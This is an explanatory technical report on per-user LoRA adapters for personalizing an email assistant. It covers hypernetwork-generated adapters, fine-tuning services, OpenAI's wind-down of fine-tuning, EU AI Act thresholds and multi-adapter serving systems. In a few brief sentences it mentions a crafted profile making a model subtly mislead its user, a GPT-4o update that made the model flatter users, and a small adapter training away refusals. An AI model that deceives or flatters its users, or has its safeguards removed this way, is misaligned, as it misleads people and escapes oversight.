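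Li and colleagues tested MTA with Llama 3 8B on 100 users per task, using 10 past items from each user for film tags and headlines, 50 for citations and scholarly titles, and 100 for ratings. The baselines included One PEFT Per User; PER-PCS, which assembles an adapter from pieces of other users' adapters without further training; and PROPER, which trains first on the whole population, then on groups, then on the individual. For headlines, MTA's ROUGE-1 was 0.240, compared with 0.215 for PROPER, 0.214 for One PEFT Per User and 0.193 for the best version of retrieval. For scholarly titles, it was 0.529 for MTA, 0.512 for PROPER, 0.484 for One PEFT Per User and 0.493 for the best version of retrieval.

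On the other tasks, MTA leads the next best method only narrowly. The accuracies for film tags are all multiples of 1/72, which suggests a test of 72 questions. MTA would then have answered 32 correctly, PROPER 31 and One PEFT Per User 30. By the same reasoning, MTA got one more citation right than PER-PCS out of 118, and its ratings were off by 22 stars in total over 111 reviews, compared with PROPER's 23. Li and colleagues used three random seeds and mark these leads as statistically significant, but another sample of users could easily reverse a lead of one question. MTA also had a lower F1 than PROPER on film tags, 0.259 against 0.316. On citations, where guessing would get half the answers right, no method exceeded 54.2%.

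Most of the gain on headlines came from other users' adapters. The rank-4 personal adapter alone scored 0.176, the merged adapter alone scored 0.237, and the two together scored 0.240. MTA skips the step in which One PEFT Per User first teaches the model the task, so the anchors' adapters also had to supply general skill at writing headlines. That skill, rather than any similarity between the anchors' writing and the new user's, may explain the gain. Li and colleagues don't report a test with randomly chosen anchors, which would help separate the two explanations. Personal training contributed more on film tags, where it raised accuracy from 36.1% to 44.4%.

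Li and colleagues expect the method to work less well for people who don't resemble any of the anchors, and the bank can go out of date as users' interests change. For the email company, the method also allows one customer's mail to influence another customer's drafts, which doesn't happen when adapters are trained separately.

### An adapter written by a second network

A system can also create a user's adapter without any training for that user. In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. Their system, Profile-to-PEFT, takes a description of a user and generates the adapter in one step.

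The base model first summarizes the user's history in words, and a search adds the past items most relevant to the current request. A frozen encoder turns this profile $p_u$ into a list of numbers $e_u$. For each matrix m in each layer l, the system appends learned codes for the matrix and the layer, and the hypernetwork $f_\theta$ outputs the two thin matrices:

$$(A^{m,l},B^{m,l})=f_\theta\big([\,e_u \,\|\, E_{\text{mod}}[m]\,\|\,E_{\text{dep}}[l]\,]\big).$$

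The codes are necessary because without them every layer would get the same adapter.

During training, the hypernetwork generates an adapter from what a user did before a certain time. The frozen base model runs with that adapter, and the loss measures how well it predicts what the user did next, so training needs no finished adapters as targets. The error signal passes back through the frozen model but updates only the hypernetwork's parameters, θ. After training on many users, the hypernetwork can generate adapters for people who were not in the training data. Training took about seven and a half hours. Generating an adapter then took 0.57 seconds per user, compared with 20 seconds to train an ordinary one.

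Tan and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5 7B on LaMP and LongLaMP, a related benchmark with longer texts such as abstracts and reviews. They used one random test group and another of the users least like those in training. The table gives average accuracy on the three classification tasks and average ROUGE-1 on six writing tasks.

| Method | Accuracy, random users | Accuracy, dissimilar users | ROUGE-1, random users | ROUGE-1, dissimilar users |
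|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 50.5% | 53.2% | 0.287 | 0.294 |
| Two retrieved items | 50.7% | 53.4% | 0.301 | 0.319 |
| Written profile and retrieval | 56.5% | 56.2% | 0.312 | 0.329 |
| Full history in the prompt | 57.5% | 57.5% | 0.310 | 0.334 |
| One task adapter for everyone | 52.2% | 53.6% | 0.295 | 0.295 |
| One PEFT Per User | 56.8% | 52.8% | 0.301 | 0.305 |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 58.0% | 58.1% | 0.322 | 0.326 |

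Profile-to-PEFT did better on average than adapters trained on each user's own history, which suggests that one person's data is often too little to train on from scratch. The separately trained adapters still did clearly better on product ratings, with an error of 0.281 for random users, compared with 0.383 for Profile-to-PEFT. Putting the full history in the prompt came close to Profile-to-PEFT throughout and was slightly better on writing for dissimilar users, but it was more than ten times slower per request.

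Tan and colleagues used the dissimilar users to test how much the profile itself mattered. Accuracy fell from 58.1% with the right profile to 57.0% with what they call a random user profile and 53.5% with a shuffled one, which is almost the unpersonalized level. For ratings, the error rose from 0.258 to 0.276 and 0.322 respectively, but it was 0.465 without personalization. Most of the improvement in rating error therefore remained without the right profile, so it probably reflects how LaMP's reviewers rate products in general.

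The variety of users in training mattered more than their number. Drawing them from 50 clusters instead of 10 raised F1 for dissimilar users from about 0.51 to 0.56. Training on all available users instead of 20% of them gave almost no improvement.

A hypernetwork also limits personalization in a way that rank does not. Once frozen, it can produce only the adapters that some profile maps to, and everything it uses about the employee has to pass through one fixed-length list of numbers. A provider could sample some of those adapters and test them before release. However, Tan and colleagues point out that someone could craft a profile whose adapter makes the model subtly mislead its user.

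### Ten examples and nobody else's data

MTA and Profile-to-PEFT both need data from many other users. Park and colleagues designed PRISP for cases where that is unacceptable and the user has only a few examples. It starts from Text-to-LoRA, an existing hypernetwork that turns a written description of a task, and not of a person, into an adapter. PRISP then places a small square matrix C between the two thin ones:

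$$\Delta W_{\text{user}}=B\,C\,A.$$

C starts as the identity matrix, so the user's adapter is initially identical to the task adapter. Training freezes A and updates B and C in a single pass through the user's ten most recent items.

With the very small Qwen3 0.6B, PRISP averaged 0.378 over six LaMP tasks on a combined scale where higher is better. One PEFT Per User averaged 0.355, retrieval with a written profile 0.332, and the model without personalization 0.297. The gains came from the classification and rating tasks. On two of the three writing tasks, PRISP had lower ROUGE-1 scores than the unpersonalized model, with 0.417 against 0.435 for scholarly titles and 0.420 against 0.441 for tweets. Ten examples were enough to change which labels and ratings the model chose, but not to reliably get it to write like the user.

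An adapter trained only on one person's data can still memorize that person's text, so sharing it carries a privacy risk. *Evaluating Memorization in Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, a 2025 workshop paper, found that parameter-efficient fine-tuning had lower privacy risks than standard fine-tuning, although some design choices unexpectedly increased memorization.

### Retrieved text or trained weights

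In *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Salemi and Zamani (2024), two of LaMP's creators, compared retrieval with per-user adapters on seven LaMP datasets, including the private email one, using only each user's own data. Retrieval improved on the unpersonalized model by 14.92% on average, and per-user adapters by 1.07%. Combining them brought a 15.98% improvement, almost exactly the sum, so the adapters seem to have added a small gain that retrieval did not supply.

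This result is far less favourable to adapters than those for One PEFT Per User. The choice of users probably explains part of the difference. Tan and colleagues' 2024 experiments used the 100 people with the longest histories, and Salemi and Zamani found that adapters help more as the history grows. Another difference is that Tan and colleagues first trained the model on each task with other people's data.

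The gains are smaller when the baseline already uses retrieval. Tan and colleagues found that adding an adapter to retrieval improved performance by 2.48% on average. In Park and colleagues' full-data test, retrieval with a written profile averaged 0.454, and adding a separately trained adapter raised this to 0.464. With ten examples per user the increase was larger, from 0.332 to 0.355, which doesn't fit the idea that adapters need long histories. But the model in that test had only 0.6 billion weights and may have made poor use of text in its prompt, and its accuracy at choosing citations in the ten-example test was close to chance with every method.

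For a new employee, the email company should begin with retrieval, which works from the first stored email and can use each new one without training. Retrieval also suits particular facts, such as what she told Omar last week. An adapter becomes worthwhile when she has a long history, when evidence of the relevant habit is scattered across many emails, or when no old email resembles the new one. Style may be another reason to train an adapter, because retrieval reproduced it poorly in the Panza tests.

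In Salemi and Zamani's experiments, adapters brought their largest gain on email subject lines, the one task with private data. They suggest that fine-tuning helps most with text the model is unlikely to have seen in pretraining. If they are right, benchmarks made of public reviews and news articles underestimate what an adapter could learn from a person's email.

### What the scores can and cannot show

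The models in these experiments whose sizes are reported have between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. That range suits the email company, but a much larger model may make better use of a profile or a long history in its prompt, leaving less for an adapter to add. The evidence on size is limited and mixed. When Tan and colleagues repeated their 2025 tests with a 3-billion-weight model, Profile-to-PEFT raised accuracy for random users by 15 points, twice the gain with the 7-billion model. The gain in ROUGE-1 was the same at both sizes.

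Each LaMP user also has only one task. An adapter trained on someone's film tags is tested on more film tags, whereas the employee's adapter would be used for complaints, apologies, price lists and whatever else she asks for. Both papers led by Tan list this as a limitation.

Another limitation of the scores is that they measure how well an output matches what the user once wrote. The employee may want an assistant that writes more clearly than she does, and she may have written curtly to one client for reasons that don't apply to the next. Tan and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rate from 1 to 5 how well answers suited a user's profile. On a set of Reddit posts, the average rose from 1.71 without personalization to 2.21 with Profile-to-PEFT, which is still low. GPT-4o was working from a description of the user, and its ratings may differ from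 the user's own.

Personalization sometimes lowered even these scores. In the 2025 tests with the 7-billion-parameter model, adapters trained on random users' own histories reduced ROUGE-1 on topic writing from 0.283 to 0.208. Personal text in the prompt can also lower scores. In Park and colleagues' ten-example test, adding a written profile reduced the score for scholarly titles from 0.435 to 0.298. An email company should therefore compare each adapter with the base model on mail from that user that was held out of training, and drop the adapter if it scores lower.

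That comparison would not show whether an adapter makes the model agree with its user's mistakes. Tan and colleagues warn that an adapter trained on a biased history could reinforce the bias and create an echo chamber, but they do not measure the effect. Training on users' approval can make a model flatter them, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update did, but that update changed the shared weights, so it is little evidence of how often personal adapters cause flattery. LaMP cannot measure the effect either, because it treats the user's own answer as correct. If the employee has quoted an outdated price in 200 emails, an adapter that repeats it is scored as correct. A useful test would use questions with known answers that the user's history contradicts, and compare the base model alone, with that history in its prompt, and with an adapter trained on that history.

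## What fine-tuning services let customers change

The email company can send its examples to a fine-tuning service instead of training adapters on its own hardware. The service runs the training and then answers requests with the tuned model. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell closed services, where the customer supplies examples and chooses a few settings, and the provider keeps the weights. Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, is more open. The customer writes the training program, uses base models with public weights, and can download the finished adapter.

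### One job from upload to use

Suppose the company wants drafts in the house style of one client firm, and tunes GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the process, which has been open only to existing customers since May 2026. The company prepares a text file in which each line pairs a request, such as "tell Omar the samples will be late", with the email the firm would have liked to send. OpenAI accepts as few as ten examples but suggests starting with 50 good ones. If those 50 change nothing, it advises rethinking the task or the prompt before collecting more. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, which covers many of the same models, also gives a minimum of ten, but warns that so few examples barely affect the answers and recommends hundreds or thousands.

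The company then uploads the file. Microsoft scans uploaded training data for harms such as hate, self-harm and violence. If any content exceeds a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. OpenAI also rejects training files it considers unsafe, and in 2025 one developer complained that OpenAI had rejected data its own public moderation tool had passed. A file of customer correspondence might be rejected because it quotes threats from angry customers, even if the firm has done nothing wrong.

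To start training, the customer chooses a base model, a training file and a training method. The customer can also set the number of passes through the data, the batch size and a multiplier on the learning rate. In OpenAI's worked example, GPT-4.1 nano is trained on ten weather questions for ten passes, which took about 15 minutes according to the timestamps. The base model can be one that has already been fine-tuned, so a customer can train in stages.

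OpenAI saves a version of the model after each pass through the training data and keeps the last three. If the final pass made the model memorize a customer's old emails instead of learning its style, the customer can test all three versions on held-out examples and use an earlier one.

Before a customer can deploy a finished model, OpenAI tests it in 13 categories, including illicit advice, hate, self-harm instructions and sexual content involving minors. Each category has its own threshold. If too many examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category was responsible. Microsoft also tests for harmful responses between training and deployment. Scanning the training file could not replace this test, because training on harmless emails might make a model less safe. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), the company continues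 to run automated safety evaluations on tuned models after deployment and monitors how customers use them.

A model that passes gets a private name made up of the base model's name, the organization's name, an optional label and a unique code. The email company replaces "gpt-4.1-nano" with this name in its requests and leaves the rest of its software unchanged. It can stop using the tuned model by switching back to the old name.

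This procedure suits a client firm better than an individual employee. By default, Google Cloud guarantees each project only one tuning job at a time, although customers can ask for more. If each job took 15 minutes, tuning models for ten thousand employees one after another would take more than three months. Microsoft deletes the deployment of a tuned model that receives no requests for 15 days. It keeps the model, and the customer can deploy it again, but a firm with one model per employee would have to do this whenever an employee took a holiday that long. Microsoft also charges by the hour for each deployed model, even if nobody uses it.

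### Adapters inside the closed services

Microsoft says it fine-tunes with LoRA. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer chooses an "adapter size", and a larger size means more trainable weights. The choices were 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stopped at 8 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. These numbers look like ranks, though Google only calls them sizes.

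OpenAI says that it uses the customer's examples to update the model's weights, which could describe either an adapter or full fine-tuning. Microsoft uses LoRA on the same GPT-4.1 models, which suggests that OpenAI may well do so too. For Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, AWS says that it makes a separate copy of the base model for each customer and trains that copy. Taken literally, this describes a second full-size model, but it may be a simplified way to tell customers that nobody else can use their version.

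| Service | What the provider says it trains | Models open to supervised tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model's weights | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano |
| Microsoft Foundry | A LoRA adapter | The same three, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and four open-weight models |
| Google Cloud | An adapter of selectable size | Gemini models, including 2.5 Pro and 3.5 Flash |
| Amazon Bedrock | A private copy of the base model | Amazon's Nova models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku |

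Reinforcement learning is available for fewer models. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* limits it to o4-mini, a reasoning model. Microsoft offers it for o4-mini and, to selected customers, for GPT-5. The provider still runs the training, but the customer writes a grader that scores the model's answers during training. A grader gives the customer more influence than a file of examples does because it can reward any quality that a program can score.

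Google's instructions include an optional evaluation after training, in which the customer picks measures of quality, such as fluency. This differs from the safety tests that OpenAI and Microsoft use to decide whether the customer may deploy the model.

Customers of a closed service can do much the same things whether or not it trains an adapter. An adapter is small, removable and easy to store beside thousands of others, but these properties benefit the provider, who loads it. Customers can delete a model tuned for Microsoft's serverless deployments at any time, but they can't download it. Even if OpenAI gave the email company an adapter for GPT-4.1, the company couldn't run it, because the correction BA is useless without the matrix W that it corrects.

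The closed services also tend to offer older models for tuning. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in April 2025, and by the summer of 2026 it was recommending GPT-5.6 models to customers whose old models it was retiring. Claude 3 Haiku dates from early 2024. Google is an exception, since its example job uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as the base model. On the other services, a customer often has to choose between tuning an older model and prompting a newer one.

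### Writing the training loop yourself

Tinker gives the customer control of the training itself. In Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the company describes four functions that the customer's program can call, while Tinker manages the processors:

- `sample` generates text with the current adapter.
- `forward_backward` runs examples through the model and computes how the error would change with each trainable weight.
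- `optim_step` uses that result to adjust the weights.
- `save_state` stores the current state of the training.

With the simplest update rule, the two middle functions compute

$$g=\nabla_{\Phi}L(\text{batch};\Theta,\Phi) \qquad\text{and then}\qquad \Phi\leftarrow\Phi-\eta\,g,$$

where Φ is the adapter, Θ the frozen base model, L the measure of error and η the learning rate. The list of numbers g, called the gradient, points in the direction that would increase the error fastest, so the update moves the adapter the opposite way.

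To train on the employee's mail, the company's program takes a few of her emails, calls `forward_backward` and `optim_step`, and repeats this with the next few. For reinforcement learning, it first calls `sample` to get several drafts and scores them with its own code, which might subtract points for any draft that promises a delivery date. It then calls `forward_backward` and `optim_step` to make high-scoring drafts more likely. The same four functions work for both methods because the customer decides what goes into L.

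This freedom matters most for training methods that no service offers as a preset option. In self-distillation fine-tuning, which researchers at MIT developed, the model learns from its own responses, guided by expert demonstrations, instead of copying the demonstrations directly as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab reports that Qwen2.5 7B scored 42.9% on a test of tool use before training, 63.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 70.6% after self-distillation. A customer who could only upload a file and set three numbers couldn't have run this experiment. The result covers only one model and one test, though, and the company that chose to report it sells the service.

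The customer also decides when to test the model. *Tinker*, a December 2025 announcement from Thinking Machines Lab, describes a way to request text from any saved checkpoint by its address, even while training continues. A customer could use this to check every few hundred steps whether the model still refuses harmful requests, and stop training if it doesn't. OpenAI runs a safety test whether or not the customer asks for one, but a training loop that the customer writes includes this kind of check only if the customer adds it.

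A customer can keep the trained weights without writing the training loop. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* describes a cloud company that trains LoRA adapters on open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma. The customer picks a model, uploads data and adjusts settings, much as with OpenAI, but can download the resulting weights and run them anywhere.

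Having a copy of an adapter is more useful when the base model is also open. The email company could then move both to another host if its provider raised prices or closed. Once the files are on someone else's server, the provider can no longer withdraw the model or monitor how the customer uses it. The post-training test and the monitoring in the closed services limit behavior only because the provider keeps the weights.

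### OpenAI winds down its service

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs, in three stages. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the dates:

| Date | Organizations that lose the ability to start a job |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Those that had never run a fine-tuning job |
| July 2, 2026 | Those that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| January 6, 2027 | All remaining customers |

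Existing tuned models stay available until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. Its August 2026 schedule gave no date for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini. The company normally promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, with an exception for safety or compliance reasons.

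OpenAI recommends replacing the email company's tuned GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-5.4 nano, but it offers no supervised fine-tuning for the newer model. The company would have to describe the firm's style in a prompt, or train again on GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini before January 6 and use that model until OpenAI retires it too. It can reuse its training file, but it can't transfer what the old model learned without training again.

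In an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for supplying context to coding agents and so benefits if customers give up on training.

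The explanation fits what OpenAI's customers used the service for. OpenAI recommended supervised fine-tuning for classification, nuanced translation, producing output in a specific format, and correcting failures to follow instructions. A better base model can do much of this from a prompt. For example, a firm might have needed training to make a 2023 model follow the rule that client messages never promise a delivery date, but it could now reasonably try stating the rule in the prompt first.

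OpenAI's explanation for the decline in demand fits less well where customers tuned to save money. According to OpenAI, the job site Indeed tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and cut the length of its prompts by 80%, which helped it grow from under one million messages a month to about 20 million. Around the time of its Ignite conference in late 2025, Microsoft reported growing demand for fine-tuning from companies that wanted fast, cheap agents, and cited Docusign, which had more than halved its cost per document. A more capable general model doesn't remove the motive to save money, although cheaper small models may weaken it. OpenAI hasn't published usage figures with its explanation, so the evidence for the decline is its own statement.

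Thinking Machines Lab expanded Tinker over the same period. The service launched with 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families, dropped its waiting list in December 2025, and had added more than 20 other models by October 2026. They range from 4 billion to a trillion weights. The company says its first users were researchers who already knew how to train models, and that business customers have since shifted its priorities towards speed, security and running the finished models. It also says some of these customers trained models that outperformed the leading general-purpose models on the customers' own tasks, including financial judgment and hardware design.

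Tinker's longer list of models is only indirect evidence of demand. Sawers reports an argument by Laurie Voss, of the software company Arize, that could explain both Tinker's growth and OpenAI's withdrawal. Voss holds that a small group of companies with dedicated machine-learning teams now trains models more than ever, while everyone else leaves the model unchanged and improves the prompts, tools and tests around it. On this view, OpenAI's service lost its purpose because it served the second group, which wanted better results from a file of examples. Cursor, which updates its model continuously, belongs to the first group and never depended on such a service.

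For the email company, OpenAI's argument is strongest for rules and formats. It is weakest for personal style, which neither a description of the user nor retrieval reproduced well in the Panza tests. Those tests used small models from 2024, so the company should repeat the comparison with a current model before paying for any training.

### How many organizations fine-tune

The available counts come from providers and are mostly old. OpenAI said in April 2024 that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its service since August 2023. That averages to dozens of models or more per organization. Every completed job produces a model, so many were probably experiments that nobody put to use. Google used the phrase "hundreds of organizations" in the title of an article about tuning Gemini. Neither figure shows how many tuned models were in regular use, or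 how many of those belonged to individuals.

Providers' product decisions are a more recent, if indirect, sign of demand. *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists additions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to gpt-oss-120b, all with open weights. Microsoft also added open-weight models to its service in late 2025. So OpenAI's decision doesn't reflect a general retreat from fine-tuning. More of the new activity now involves models that customers could also get elsewhere, which makes them less dependent on one company's schedule for retiring models.

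### Who answers for a tuned model

OpenAI says tuned models are entirely under the customer's control and tells customers to run their own evaluations in addition to its 13-category test, so passing that test doesn't certify a model as suitable for a particular use. In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained them. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain when a company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one. The main criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and even then the new provider's duties cover only the modification. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a customer would need to train on more than about 5 trillion, assuming the same computation per token. The employee's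 300,000 tokens fall short by a factor of more than 16 million. Nearly all adapter customers therefore avoid these duties, though the Act may impose others on them for the products they build and on the firms that use those products. Because the threshold is based on computing power rather than changes in behavior, a customer could train away a model's refusals with a very small adapter and stay far below it.

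## Serving many adapters from one base model, and the cost

A service that holds adapters for ten thousand employees must answer any employee's request within seconds, although each employee writes only a few emails a day. If each adapter ran on its own copy of the base model, nearly all the copies would sit idle. To avoid that waste, one copy has to serve many employees at the same time.

### Why separate adapters can share a batch

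Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which handle a request in two stages. In the prefill stage, the GPU processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. In the decode stage, it produces one more token per step. Each decode step uses all the model's weights, which the GPU has to read from its memory. An Nvidia A100, a common data-centre GPU, can read about 1.9 terabytes per second, so reading the email company's 16-gigabyte model takes about 8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for a single token takes far less time, so when a GPU serves one person, its arithmetic units are idle for most of each step.

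Batching uses that time by having the GPU read each weight once and apply it to many requests. In *Punica*, Chen, Ye and colleagues found that increasing the batch from 1 request to 32 lengthened a decode step from 11 to 13 milliseconds when the texts were short, so the GPU produced about 27 times as many tokens per second. With longer texts, the step went from 17 to 34 milliseconds, a 16-fold gain in tokens per second.

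Merged adapters rule this out, because the GPU would have to hold and read 32 different 16-gigabyte models to serve 32 people.

With separate adapters, the server can compute the base model's part for the whole batch at once. Papers on serving write a token's list of numbers as a row x and not as a column, which reverses the order of the matrices. Here A has $d_{in}$ rows and r columns, B has r rows and $d_{out}$ columns, and B includes the scaling factor α/r. For n requests with inputs $x_1$ to $x_n$, the server computes

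$$\begin{pmatrix}y_1\\ \vdots\\ y_n\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\ \vdots\\ x_n\end{pmatrix}W+\begin{pmatrix}x_1A_1B_1\\ \vdots\\ x_nA_nB_n\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first term is one large multiplication with a single W. The second adds little arithmetic, but it requires the GPU to read the adapters as well. If all 32 requests use different adapters of 84 megabytes each, the GPU reads another 2.7 gigabytes per step, 17% more than for the base model alone. At the A100's memory bandwidth, this extra reading takes about 1.4 milliseconds.

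### Punica and S-LoRA

The many small multiplications in the second term are hard to run efficiently on a GPU. Looping over the adapters one at a time leaves most of the GPU unused, and copying them all into one block before multiplying adds a lot of memory traffic. Punica instead uses a special kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU, which sorts the batch by adapter and processes all the requests for each adapter together. One launch of the kernel computes xA for every request, and a second multiplies the results by B. At rank 16, xA has only 16 numbers per request, too few to occupy the GPU, so the first launch splits the long input among groups of processors and adds up their partial results. The second launch splits the long output instead.

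For one adapted matrix, the two launches took about 42 microseconds with a single request. With 64 requests for 64 different adapters, they took 75 microseconds at rank 16 and 118 at rank 64. When some of the requests shared adapters, the time hardly rose.

Chen and colleagues tested Punica on generating whole answers, using Llama 2 models with rank-16 adapters on every weight matrix and batches of up to 32 requests. With the 7-billion-parameter model on one A100, Punica generated 1,044 tokens per second, whether the requests all used the same adapter or each used a different one. They report 12 times the throughput of earlier systems, with 2 milliseconds of added delay per token. Reading the adapters from memory would alone take about 1.4 milliseconds.

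The factor of 12 comes mostly from batching requests across adapters. The earlier systems could only batch requests for the same model, so they processed requests one at a time when each used a different adapter. When every request used the same adapter, vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, reached 1,140 tokens per second, slightly faster than Punica. vLLM was running the base model with no adapter, so the difference of about 8% is a fair estimate of how much the adapters slow serving.

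Punica's scheduler can ignore the mix of adapters because it barely affects speed. The scheduler sends each new request to the busiest GPU that still has room. Lightly loaded GPUs then finish their work and go idle, and the operator can stop renting them. If a GPU runs out of memory during long answers, the scheduler moves its newest request to another GPU, which reprocesses the prompt and the tokens written so far. In an hour-long test on 16 GPUs, most were either running full batches or idle.

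Punica's design leaves open how to manage memory when there are thousands of adapters of different sizes. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps all the adapters in the server's main memory, which is larger and cheaper than GPU memory, and copies to the GPU only those that the current batch uses. The GPU also has to store the key-value cache, the intermediate results for text it has already processed, which grows with every token. Adding and removing adapters and caches of different sizes leaves gaps in GPU memory that are too small to reuse.

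S-LoRA avoids this by dividing the adapter weights and the key-value cache into pages of the same size. Each page holds as many numbers as the model uses to represent a token, which is 4,096 in a 7-billion-parameter Llama. A matrix of keys for S tokens fills S pages, and an adapter matrix of rank R fills R pages. Any free page can therefore hold part of the cache or part of an adapter, and an adapter's pages needn't be adjacent. While one batch runs, S-LoRA also checks the queue and loads the adapters for the next batch.

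S-LoRA was tested with rank-8 adapters for Llama 7B on one A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. It completed 8.05 requests per second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. The requests were artificial, with prompts and answers of 8 to 512 tokens. Throughput hardly fell because the number of adapters in use at once depends on the batch size, not on the total number of adapters. A system that kept a separate merged copy of the model for each adapter completed 2.04 requests per second with 5 adapters and ran out of memory with 100.

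Sheng and colleagues also tried merging adapters into a single shared copy of the model and switching between them from batch to batch. This was faster than S-LoRA's method with one adapter, but with more than two, switching took too long. Main memory limits how many adapters can be stored. The largest machine in their tests had 670 gigabytes, enough for about 8,000 of the email company's rank-16 adapters, so adapters for ten thousand employees would require a second machine or a smaller rank.

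### Waiting for an adapter to load

The employee's adapter is rarely on the GPU when she asks for a draft, because she was last active hours earlier. In *Punica*, Chen and colleagues put the time to copy a rank-16 adapter from main memory at about 2 milliseconds, short enough to happen during a decode step of about 30 milliseconds. In *Toppings*, Li, Lu and colleagues measured much longer delays, from 13.6 milliseconds at rank 32 to 73.6 at rank 256. Their rank-32 adapter covered only attention matrices and should have been no larger than Punica's, so the gap probably comes from the hardware and software rather than the amount of data.

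These delays also affect people whose adapters are already loaded. Servers normally use continuous batching, which lets a new request join the running batch between steps. In many systems, the server first pauses all other responses while it loads the new request's adapter and processes the prompt. With 512 rank-64 adapters on Llama 2 7B, loading pauses took up 13% of the average request's serving time at three requests per second and 29% at nine. At the higher rate, the median request was interrupted 25 times.

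Keeping every adapter on the GPU would remove the pauses but leave less memory for the key-value cache. Li and colleagues calculate that one rank-64 adapter on three attention matrices takes as much memory as the cache for 200 tokens. In newer models, adapters displace more tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has fewer key and value heads, so its cache takes only 131 kilobytes per token, and the email company's rank-16 adapter displaces 640 tokens.

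Toppings shortens the wait by starting work on the server's CPUs, which are otherwise mostly idle. While the adapter is being copied to the GPU, the CPUs compute xAB from the copy already in main memory, and the GPU computes xW as usual. The two results must be combined in every layer, and a naive implementation of this increased latency by 79%. Shared memory and a special signalling routine reduced that overhead to less than a millisecond. Compared with S-LoRA and another recent system, Toppings served requests up to 1.7 times as fast on average, and it was only 7% slower than an ideal server with every adapter already on the GPU. *CaraServe* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reported a speed-up of up to 1.4 times for an earlier version of the design.

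A simpler remedy is to load adapters in the background while the GPU continues with other requests. *LoRA Serving*, the documentation for SGLang, another open-source serving program, reports that this cut the median time to the first token by about 35% in a test designed to make loading the bottleneck. But background loading can also slow the server down by causing it to process prompts separately. Suppose four requests arrive for four adapters, each adapter takes 2 milliseconds to load, and a prefill takes 20 milliseconds for one prompt or all four. Loading all the adapters first and processing the prompts together takes 4 × 2 + 20 = 28 milliseconds. If each prompt starts as soon as its own adapter loads, the server may process them one at a time, which takes 2 + 4 × 20 = 82 milliseconds. SGLang therefore leaves background loading off by default.

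### One customer's rank can slow another's drafts

Adapters of different ranks can share a batch, but the large ones slow the small ones down. One of Punica's kernels pads every adapter in a batch to the highest rank present. Li and colleagues found that the length of a decode step then grows in proportion to the number of requests times the highest rank. S-LoRA's kernel doesn't pad, and there the time grows with the sum of the ranks. For a batch S in which request i uses rank $r_i$,

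$$T_{\text{padded}}=\alpha_1\,|S|\max_{i\in S} r_i+\beta_1,\qquad T_{\text{unpadded}}=\alpha_2\sum_{i\in S} r_i+\beta_2,$$

where operators fit the constants to their own model and hardware. Both formulas matched the measurements closely.

The best server for a new request therefore depends on the kernel. In an example from Li and colleagues, one server has 24 rank-32 requests, another has 16 rank-64 requests, and no step may take more than 36 milliseconds. A new rank-64 request then arrives. With padding, all 25 requests on the first server would run at rank 64 and a step would take 38.0 milliseconds, so only the second server, at 35.9, would meet the limit. Without padding, only the first server would meet it, at 35.9 milliseconds, because the second would take 37.1. Toppings uses the fitted formulas to make this choice for every request.

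In *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured delays for the slowest requests, using the time within which 95% of requests received their first token. For rank-8 adapters on Llama 7B, this time was 84% longer on a server shared with rank-128 adapters than on one handling the same amount of purely rank-8 traffic. An adapter can therefore slow another customer's drafts even though it doesn't affect their wording. The email company can prevent this by giving everyone the same rank, which isn't an option for a provider that lets customers choose the rank.

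LoRAServe groups adapters of similar rank on the same servers. At regular intervals it estimates the demand for each adapter, works out how many servers each rank requires, and reassigns the adapters to keep the load even. Each server stores only its own adapters and fetches any other from another server over a fast network. On traffic from a large company, LoRAServe handled up to twice as many requests as S-LoRA within the same time limits, and up to 20% more than Toppings. For the same work, it needed 50% fewer GPUs than S-LoRA and 17% fewer than Toppings.

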